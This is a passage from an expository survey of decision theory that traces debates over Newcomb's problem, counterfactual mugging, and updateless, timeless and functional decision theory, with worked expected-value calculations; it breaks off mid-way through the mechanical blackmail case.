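The causal calculation depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to make each bet. If she considers the two bets equally likely before the announcement, hearing "you will lose" leaves her 90% confident in the Yankees, as the calculation assumes. But if she is already certain that she will back the Yankees, she will infer from the same announcement that the Red Sox are going to win, and she will want to change her bet. There is also a problem if someone would bet on the Red Sox on hearing that she will win, and on the Yankees on hearing that she will lose, because the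 predictor can make no true announcement to her before a game that the Yankees win. Meacham therefore stipulates that only people whose dispositions allow a true announcement may bet, and that followers of both theories qualify.

Allowing for those complications, the case is awkward for one-boxers who rely on average winnings. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's 2012 version of their argument, which holds that if everyone knows a strategy does better on average, it is rational to play it. Everyone can know that backing the Yankees does better on average, so the argument implies that backing them is rational. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, someone can devise one case where the first does better and another where the second does.

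Ahmed answered the baseball case in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to Schwarz, Ahmed argues that an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once she knows that she will win her bet, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees, so betting on the Red Sox is not foreseeably worse. But the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has no such information, and can foresee when she chooses that she will probably be poor.

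Schwarz replies that this gives up what made the argument attractive. It seemed to rest only on who ends up with the money, which anyone could accept before choosing a theory. Counting only what each act leads the agent to expect, given their evidence at the time of choice, already ranks acts as EDT does. Schwarz, himself a causal theorist, admits that a causal theorist who counts only people with the same sum in the box likewise assumes their own theory. The baseball case means that a follower of EDT must say which averages matter before appealing to average winnings, though it does not show that CDT is right.

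### Choosing as one would have wanted to be bound

The follower of EDT could also offer the excuse that she would have backed the Yankees every time if she could have bound herself before the predictor spoke. Arntzenius and colleagues made the same excuse for Eve. Under the general idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

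Meacham shows that the principle helps EDT more than the principle's causal defenders would like. It excuses the losses of a follower of EDT in the baseball case, and also in a version of Newcomb's problem that Gibbard and Harper had used against EDT, in which both boxes are transparent. She sees what is in the boxes and takes both. Because the predictor foresees this, she usually finds only $1,000. But if she could bind herself before looking, she would commit to taking one box and would usually get the million.

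The principle doesn't do the same for CDT. Suppose the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. Nothing she did to bind herself could influence it, so a follower of CDT would still take both boxes and still be poor, however much self-control she had. The argument from riches would still apply to CDT, while the cases in which EDT does badly would no longer count against EDT. A causal theorist who excuses Eve in this way therefore can't use the baseball case against EDT.

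In another example, a follower of CDT does gain from binding himself. A man knows that Death has very probably predicted which of two cities he will go to, Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting for him there. He starts halfway between them, tired and thirsty, and chooses one step at a time. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death is there, so if he follows CDT he soon turns round. Meacham calculates that he will spend four unnecessary hours walking back and forth in the desert before approaching night and man-eating jackals drive him to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

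Meacham still rejects the principle. He argues that a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, because it has more options. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself only means that she would have been fine in a different situation. Omniscience would be useful too, he remarks, but we do not ignore the bad advice a theory gives to people who lack it. He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result does not count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding.

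Some theories can avoid it, and Meacham constructs one to prove the point. Let a strategy be a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes what she believes and wants at the time. His rule scores each strategy S by its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum runs over the ways w that the world could be. Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows S. According to cohesive decision theory, she should find the strategy with the highest score and perform the act it assigns to her present situation. This is the act she would have bound herself to from the start if she had been able to. Like ordinary expected utility, the formula has an evidential and a causal version, depending on how we read the supposition.

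The evidential version recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the prediction came before the agent's birth and even if the boxes are transparent. It also recommends betting on the Yankees in the baseball case and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Before the journey, the strategy of paying is worth −$10,990 and that of refusing −$990,000, and the agent sticks to the better strategy once she is in town. The causal version evaluates a strategy by what following it would cause, so it doesn't recommend taking one box merely because doing so would be good evidence about a prediction made before the agent's birth.

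In Satan's apple, both versions allow Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces but don't require it, because no finite number is best and Meacham counts any sufficiently good strategy as permissible. Gauthier's and McClennen's theories are stricter and forbid her to go on if she has planned to stop, but they apply only to people who have made a plan. Meacham's rule requires no plan, foresight or willpower, so, like UDT, it applies even to problems a person has never thought about.

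The rule has drawbacks, and Meacham lists several. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the best strategy is to take one box whatever one sees. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one follower in a hundred will see an empty box, take it, and leave the $1,000 in the other box, knowing for certain that she gains nothing by it. The rule also gives bad advice to an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but will probably drink if she goes. The strategy "go, and don't drink" has the highest score, so by the rule she should go. The score assumes she will keep to the strategy, even though she probably won't.

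Many people asked Meacham why an agent should follow her initial beliefs when she now knows better. He answers that what she has learned still counts, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of knowledge. He thinks the complaint that she should maximise expected utility by her present beliefs assumes the theory in dispute. That is a fair reply to this version of the complaint, but the person with the empty box can complain without citing any theory, because she can see what each option will give her.

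It is also unclear which beliefs count as the initial ones. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if she had no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her position. He finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs she ever had. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set of beliefs to hold without evidence. If there isn't, two people who now agree about everything could have different duties because their initial beliefs differed.

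### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought that a causal decision theorist could take one box without adopting a new theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that the usual analysis of Newcomb's problem leaves out one of the causes, the decision itself.

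Spohn begins with the toxin puzzle. A causal diagram of the puzzle normally includes drinking, the illness, the scanner's reading and the reward. Spohn adds the state of mind in which the agent decides. If she decides only at noon, when the toxin is in front of her, that state comes too late to affect the scanner, and she will decide not to drink. But the offer requires her to decide before midnight. A decision made by then causes the scanner to register her intention and causes her to drink the next day. The reward far outweighs a few hours of sickness, so CDT recommends deciding to drink.

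The agent must then carry out her decision. On Spohn's account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, or even to think about reconsidering, so when the time comes she drinks the whole glass.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the act match closely though neither causes the other, so something else must explain the match. In 1982 Eells drew a diagram in which an unknown factor causes both, and used it to support two-boxing. Spohn draws a similar diagram but suggests that the common cause is the agent's decision, not a hidden factor. If the decision influences the prediction, then deciding to take one box brings about the million, and it is the best decision by purely causal standards.

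He contrasts two stories about smoking to show that he has not adopted EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he accepts CDT's conclusion that a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, he concludes that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second story.

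One objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start to deliberate in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn replies that a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when she deliberates. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, though they have never considered the question, and he thinks decisions can be settled in the same way. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of his account of the toxin.

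It is a serious weakness. If the agent had settled the matter before the prediction, she was in Burgess's first stage, where two-boxers also recommend one-boxing. If she had not, her present decision cannot influence the prediction, and Spohn gives her no causal reason to leave the $1,000. Even when the early decision is rational, CDT approves that choice rather than the later one. Schwarz makes this point about binding in general. In his view, a rational agent may take one box because she is carrying out a plan, but she cannot rationally decide at that moment to take one box.

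He also doubts that we should commit ourselves to one-boxing before we know which problems we will meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people who would take both boxes there, and nothing for people who would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in this new problem. If the demon is right 99% of the time, people disposed to two-box in the original problem can expect $991,000, and people disposed to one-box can expect $11,000. The disposition to one-box therefore costs $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem, so it is worth having only if the original problem is more likely than Newcomb's Revenge.

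A reader of Schwarz's post answered that we are much more likely to meet people who reward trustworthiness than demons who punish it. People constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and they reward those who would not abuse that trust. The reader thought this a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation, so an act that loses them money may not leave them worse off overall.

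## 2006 to 2010: judging whole policies from before the evidence

Spohn's argument for one-boxing works only if the agent decided before the predictor examined her. A few years earlier, other writers had begun to look for a rule under which an agent who had decided nothing in advance would also one-box. They concentrated on cases in which the agent can see what the predictor has done before she chooses, where EDT and CDT lead to the same choice.

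### Boxes the agent can see into

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, as before. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces to Drescher a form of the problem in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

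Suppose she looks and sees the million. Taking one box now gets her $1,000,000 for certain, and taking both gets her $1,001,000. Under CDT, she should take both because her choice cannot affect the contents. Under EDT, she should also take both, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If she sees that the second box is empty, she should still take the thousand under both theories.

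Every step of this problem has a counterpart in Parfit's hitchhiker.

| Transparent boxes | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The predictor judges what she would do on seeing a full box | The driver judges what she would do on reaching town |
| It fills the box | The driver gives her a ride |
| She sees the million | She stands at the cash machine |
| She leaves the $1,000 | She pays the $1,000 |
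| She takes both boxes | She walks away without paying |
| It leaves the box empty, and she takes the $1,000 | The driver leaves her in the desert |

The payoffs correspond too. If we subtract $1,001,000 from every amount in the box problem, taking both boxes when the second is full comes to $0, leaving the thousand comes to −$1,000, and finding the second box empty comes to −$1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages before the subtraction are

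Leaves the $1,000 on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Takes both on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

and after it they are the −$10,990 and −$990,000 of the two kinds of traveller. It is therefore hard to hold that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent in front of the full box should take everything. The hitchhiker has made a promise, but her payoffs already include any guilt about breaking it.

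The predictor's rule needs careful wording. If it fills the second box for anyone it predicts will take one box, an agent could decide to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, and the predictor would be wrong about her whatever it did. Meacham avoided this by excluding such agents. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, rather than on what she ends up doing. For example, the predictor could predict what she would do on seeing a full box, and that prediction can be accurate for any agent.

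### A coin that has already landed

In Newcomb's problem, someone who leaves the thousand dollars behind gets a million, but in March 2009 Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* described a case in which the agent gets nothing for her sacrifice. Omega, a perfectly honest being, tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over $100 if the coin landed tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for $100.

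Before the toss, the two policies are worth

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950

Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

but once Omega has made its request, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. These figures treat Omega as infallible, but it needs to be right only slightly more than 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy.

Nesov ruled out the usual ways of avoiding the dilemma. The agent can't commit herself in advance, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refuses Omega, because she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. She will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so she can't suppose that a copy of her is collecting the $10,000 in a parallel world, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics would allow.

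Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse, although followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states the corresponding consistency principle, that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. Strotz's planner violated this principle because his tastes changed, but the agent who meets Omega wants the same things throughout.

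In Nesov's case, the agent's plan conflicts with her later choice because what she gets after heads depends on what she would do after tails. If she waits until the coin has landed tails and then considers only the outcomes that are still possible, she leaves out the payoff after heads, which is the main benefit of being willing to pay. Deciding whether to take an umbrella involves no such connection. Someone can plan tonight for each possible forecast or wait for the forecast and then decide, and she will reach the same answer either way, because what she would do on a dry day doesn't affect how wet she gets on a rainy one.

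Gauthier's test from 1994 does not support paying, because the agent who pays ends up $100 worse off than she would have been with no commitment. She is like his unlucky farmer, except that she has not made a promise.

### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Dai published in August 2009, proposes a rule that recommends paying. The rule later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai designed it for an artificial agent, which he described as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. In its developed form, the procedure has four steps.

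1. List every policy the agent could follow.
2. Score each policy by its expected utility, using the prior, which is the set of probabilities that the agent starts with before she has observed anything.
3. Select the policy with the highest score.
4. Perform the act that this policy assigns to what the agent has in fact observed.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

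EU(f) = Σ M(f,E)·U(E)

where each E is a complete course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f,E) is the probability of E on the supposition that the agent implements f. Meacham's rule, published in 2010, scores strategies in much the same way.

For the transparent boxes, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, there are four policies to score.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Score |
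|---|---|---|
| Take only the second | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the second | Take only the second | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second | $10,010 |

The first policy does best. The agent then looks at the boxes, and leaves the thousand if she sees the million. In Nesov's case she has only two policies to compare, and paying has the higher expected value by $4,950. She uses the fact that the coin landed tails only at the fourth step, to determine which part of the policy to carry out.

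An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and more accurate forecasts score better. Its best policy is to give the proportion of red balls remaining, so if the first ball is red, it then says 4/9. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, but the updateless agent reaches it by working out which response to each sequence of draws would score best on average.

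Dai's first version compared outputs only for the input the agent had received. He changed it in February 2010 to compare whole policies, because choices made separately can fail to coordinate. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either letter, but the policy "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" wins every time.

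Besides comparing policies, the agent has to score them as if she had not yet looked, which is the other half of Dai's idea. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if she sees the full box, treats that as settled, and then asks which policy is best, she will still choose one that takes both boxes. They show that CDT, changed in both respects, also takes only one box in the transparent case, because in their diagrams the agent's policy is a cause of the prediction. This is plausible if she already had the policy when the predictor examined her, but much less so in Meacham's example, where the prediction was made before she was born.

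### Timeless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky had meanwhile been developing timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. He summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in August 2009 and gave a longer account in *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, including the output of every other instance or simulation of it.

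Yudkowsky explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. We know exactly how each is built, but we have not worked out the answer. If we learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, we infer that the Venus calculator does too, although neither affects the other. Standard rules for causal diagrams imply that someone who knows both machines' starting states in full should learn nothing about one from the other. He therefore added a node to the diagram for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

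TDT gives the agent's decision a node of this kind. To evaluate an act, she supposes that her computation returns that act and works out what else in the diagram would be different. An accurate prediction of her choice depends on this node, just as the second calculator's display depends on the node for its calculation, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not depend on her decision's node.

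Yudkowsky also lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the cases that TDT solves. The reason appears to be that even after a TDT agent sees that she is in town and updates on it, she can still ask what would have happened if her computation had returned "refuse". Someone looking at wet grass can likewise ask whether it would be wet if the sprinkler had been off. The driver's judgement depends on the computation, so if it had returned "refuse", the driver would have left her behind.

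How Omega's coin lands, however, does not depend on what she decides. Once a TDT agent has learned that it landed tails, she treats it as tails whichever act she considers, and paying loses her $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's verdict as seemingly undefined, but on this reading she refuses. UDT differs because it still gives heads its original weight. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his summary that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem that TDT left open.

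The problem is awkward for him because he had argued against CDT on the grounds that a good decision theory should be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to replace it with another. He called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". But a TDT agent who expects to meet Omega would want to become someone who pays, just as a CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would want to become a one-boxer.

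Neither theory was complete. Both require the agent to know what would follow if a computation returned a different output from the one it actually returns. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify, and Yudkowsky said his own account of how outcomes depend on a computation's output had visible gaps.

### Should she pay?

The argument for paying is that the agent should do what she would have wanted herself to do before the coin fell. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines that the coin lands heads and Omega tells the agent it would have given her $10,000, but its simulation showed that she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she had been someone who pays. The commenter argues that since heads and tails were equally likely, she should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

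Another commenter offered a more ordinary case. A lottery sells tickets for $100 each, with a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left, and one of them is the winner. You are out when the sellers call, so a friend buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Most people would feel that they owe it to him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But as others replied, you have a reason to pay that Nesov's agent lacks, because you want to protect a continuing friendship and want your friend to do the same again.

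A refuser can accept that being a payer was the better gamble but deny that this matters now that the gamble is over. Nothing she does can bring about the $10,000, because the situation in which Omega would have paid it does not exist. The hitchhiker who pays can answer a similar complaint by saying that she would be dead if she were not a payer, but someone who pays Omega has gained nothing from being a payer and would be $100 richer if she were a refuser.

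Higher stakes make the case for refusing more vivid. Some commenters imagined Omega saying that it would have greatly benefited humanity if the coin had landed heads, and now asking the agent to murder fifteen people. Under UDT, she should do it if the benefit is large enough. One participant objected that she would be more likely to have gone mad than to have received such an offer. That is a good practical point, but it doesn't resolve the case if we stipulate that she is sane and Omega is honest. Some of those who would pay the $100 were also willing to accept that she should commit the murders.

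In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. People who always pay end up with $9,900 every time, and people who always refuse end up with nothing, which seems to favour the payer. But EDT also recommends paying here, because paying is good evidence that the agent would have paid on the other result. The symmetrical game is therefore closer to Newcomb's problem, and someone who pays in it can still refuse in the original game, where she knows that she will get nothing in return.

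*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the agent's decision as affecting both a heads-universe and a tails-universe, which carry equal weight. Dai had suggested that an agent's probabilities for possible worlds could be part of its preferences, measuring how much it cares about what happens in each. On this interpretation paying makes sense, because the agent gives up $100 in one world to get $10,000 in another. But then whether it should pay depends on whether it cares about worlds it knows are not actual, and an agent that does not care about them is making no mistake.

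*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that we instead think of the payer as cooperating with her past self, and treat this as a consideration from outside decision theory. This view makes paying easier to understand, but accepting it means conceding much of what CDT's defenders say, since they can agree that a person who values such cooperation should pay.

### Which prior counts

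The value of +$4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that probability comes from, since the agent learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same moment, when Omega tells her. The coin is deterministic, so an observer who knew enough physics could have predicted the result all along and would have given heads a probability of zero. The argument for paying therefore needs a prior that includes the rules of the game but not the result of the toss.

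Facts of arithmetic make the choice of prior harder still. Suppose that Omega replaces the coin toss with the question of whether the millionth digit of π is odd. If the agent's prior treats the two answers as equally likely, UDT requires her to pay when she loses. If her prior includes the truths of arithmetic, UDT requires her to refuse. It is not obvious how uncertain her prior should be about a digit she could have calculated.

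She also has to consider what else she might have met. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega, and nothing to people who would have paid. Let n be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega and 1 − n the probability that she will meet Omega. The two policies are then worth

Pay Omega: (1 − n) × $4,950

Refuse Omega: n × $10,000

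so paying is the better policy only if n is below about 33.1%. If the two beings are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. An updateless agent with that prior keeps her $100 even when Omega is standing in front of her. UDT therefore does not recommend paying in every version of the case, and Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge makes the same trouble for a general disposition to one-box.

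Defenders of paying replied that the agent can ignore No-mega because Omega has appeared and No-mega has not. Another commenter pointed out that this reply is hard to combine with UDT. If the agent may use the fact that Omega has appeared, it is unclear why she may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails, in which case she should refuse. If she may use neither fact, she has to judge from a prior in which No-mega was still possible. The better reply, also raised in the discussion, is that beings like No-mega were always much less likely than beings like Omega. But this has to be true of the prior, and Nesov did not specify whether it is.

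Even if we can identify the right prior, an agent who never held it may ask why she should follow it. As in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT has good reason to commit herself in advance. But that gives her no reason to pay if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

The prior used to judge an artificial agent's policy may be its programmer's. A comment on Dai's post proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its programmer had time to write down the best response to every possible input, and looks up the entry for the input it has received. A programmer who does not yet know how the coin will land wants a machine that pays, so she has a reason to build one. The machine itself has a reason to pay only if it shares the aims she had before the toss, when she still valued what would happen after heads. A person who meets Omega has no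 such programmer. She can work out what someone in her position would have chosen before the toss, but that gives her no reason to hand over $100 unless she already thinks she should choose as she would have then.

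## 2015 to 2020: functional decision theory and its argument from utility

Neither Yudkowsky nor Dai could say in general what would follow if a computation returned a different output. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, took up the problem because they wanted to define the best decision for an artificial agent. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out that a deterministic agent will take only one of its available actions. To rank the others, we have to imagine the agent doing something it won't do, and they thought nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of how to do that.

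MIRI proposed functional decision theory (FDT), and Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at length in 2017. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), FDT generalises UDT and is the successor to TDT, which mistakenly conditioned on observations. A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and Schwarz, who had refereed it, explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Levinstein and Soares gave another version of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which the *Journal of Philosophy* published.

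### What depends on a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares build on the earlier example of two calculators, this time adding 6,288 and 1,048. If both work properly, they will show 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

Causal dependence is a special case of this. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A coincidence does not establish dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

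An agent's way of deciding is also a function, because it takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. As in TDT, an accurate prediction of her choice and the choice of a twin who reasons exactly as she does both depend on this function's output. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the prediction still depends on the output, but less strongly.

The three theories differ in what an agent should suppose when she considers an act *a*. Let V be the utility she ends up with and x what she has observed. She should choose the *a* that maximises

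EDT: E(V | she observes x, and she does *a*)

CDT: E(V | she observes x, and do(she does *a*))

FDT: E(V | do(her decision function returns *a* on input x))

E stands for expected value, and "do" for an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal diagrams, which sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes how FDT differs from CDT with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A follower of CDT intervenes on her action in a diagram of causes, while a follower of FDT intervenes on her function in a diagram that also shows what depends logically on it.

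In FDT, much as in UDT, the agent uses her observations to identify which output of her function she is choosing, but not to rule out worlds in which she would have seen something else.

In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the rule gives the same values as EDT: $990,000 for returning "one box" and $11,000 for returning "both boxes". A follower of FDT therefore takes one box and, knowing that she will, is 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this gives her a reason to take the thousand as well. They argue that she cannot suppose that her function returns "both boxes" and leave the prediction as it is. That would be like supposing that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 although the sum is still 7,336.

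They treat the dominance argument the same way. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better if we hold the prediction fixed, but much worse if we hold fixed how well predictions match choices. Each theory of expected utility differs in what it holds fixed, and so has its own version of dominance. They conclude that dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

### Taking one box and smoking

FDT gives the same advice as EDT in Newcomb's problem but the same advice as CDT in the smoking lesion problem. To apply the rule there, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and that she cannot tell whether she does. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that she would smoke if she did not have it. The outputs of the function she runs if she has the lesion are worth

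Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Abstain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of her 1% chance of escaping cancer if she has the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of her 99% chance if she doesn't. Changing the output changes whether she smokes but not whether she has the lesion, so smoking is better by p × $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the problem, because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires and because it is unfair to a follower of EDT. If everyone around her followed EDT too, none of them would smoke and there would be no correlation for her to worry about.

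The paired offers to bind one's choice in advance serve mainly as a reply to Gibbard and Harper, who thought that no rational agent could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. A follower of CDT accepts only the offer for Newcomb's problem, which was meant to show that the two problems differ. On FDT's account, they differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

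Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether she should take one box without a contract as a separate question. Their main arguments on that question concern the transparent boxes, where, under FDT, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when the million is visible.

### Three arguments for leaving the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT who knew early enough that they would face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to leave the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to predictably act as if you had. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, while a follower of FDT doesn't need it. They add that using a correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standard, whereas by CDT's standard it is rational to stop using CDT in future problems. Joyce told them in 2015 that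 he accepts this inconsistency over time as rational, and Burgess accepts it too.

Their next argument concerns the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. But a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold so that she could not see the million. Suppose she wears it and the predictor bases its prediction on what she will do blindfolded. She then takes one box and can expect $990,000. Without it, she takes both boxes and can expect $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. A follower of FDT leaves the thousand either way, so she has no use for the blindfold.

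A follower of CDT has no reason to wear the blindfold either, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them. In this problem, the argument favours FDT over EDT but not over CDT.

The last argument is that followers of FDT almost always find the box full, because anyone capable of predicting these agents can see that followers of FDT will leave the thousand and that the others won't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that supporters of every theory should be pleased to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They find it strange to think that another theory could be correct and that parents would therefore have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

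Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this one. They would recommend binding or blindfolding oneself if that were needed to get more utility. But they object that an agent who relies on such devices has to give something up for a benefit that a follower of FDT gets without any sacrifice, and misses the benefit when no device is available.

The case for FDT therefore rests on the utility its followers get. Parfit could have shared the parents' pleasure without accepting the theory, because he held that a belief about rationality can be useful but false.

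### Whose winnings to compare

The argument from utility also requires care in choosing which people to compare, as a case that Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce shows. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them braver but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which makes life in the country worse (−30). Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which makes life better (+10). Not shooting is worth 0.

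From these figures, people who shoot end up with −16.7 on average, far less than those who hold fire. But if her shooting does not make the lesion more likely, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2. Levinstein and Soares find the case underspecified for FDT because it leaves out how the lesion and the agent's reasoning together produce the act. On the version they work out, FDT recommends shooting. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

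Two-boxers explain their poverty in much the same way. A follower of FDT may have to give this explanation too, even in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT should then take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her decision function. If most brown-eyed people take one box, one-boxers will be much richer on average, and she will also have to answer the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

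A predictor that relies on statistical patterns among people may be the more realistic kind. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could build one with present-day methods, and that it would be accurate enough for CDT and EDT to recommend different choices. If it used facts such as a person's age and course grades rather than a model of her reasoning, FDT would recommend the same choice as CDT. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and she could not tell whether she was the simulation. He argues that CDT would then recommend taking one box, because her choice might cause the million to be put in it.

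If Neal is right on both points, FDT and CDT often agree about how to treat a predictor, but they still disagree about twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin is simulating the other, and Neal holds that each should defect.

Followers of FDT can deal with the difficulty about averages by comparing whole populations, each following one theory, instead of comparing people who happen to act differently. If everyone in Joyce's country shot, the average result would be +2, and if nobody did, it would be 0. If everyone took both boxes in front of the eye-colour predictor, each person would be $1,000 richer than if everyone took one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, based on enforcing one decision theory on a whole population. But under certain assumptions, a new theory called personal decision theory does best by this measure.

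### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment called mechanical blackmail to show that FDT can do better than both its rivals. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay. The agent receives a blackmail letter from her.

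According to CDT and EDT, she should pay, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this and so targets people who follow either theory. Those people would have preferred to commit in advance to refusing.

A follower of FDT compares the two outputs of her function as if she did not yet know whether she would get a letter. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Then

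Pay on receiving the letter: −$1,000

Refuse on receiving the letter: e × (−$1,000,000)

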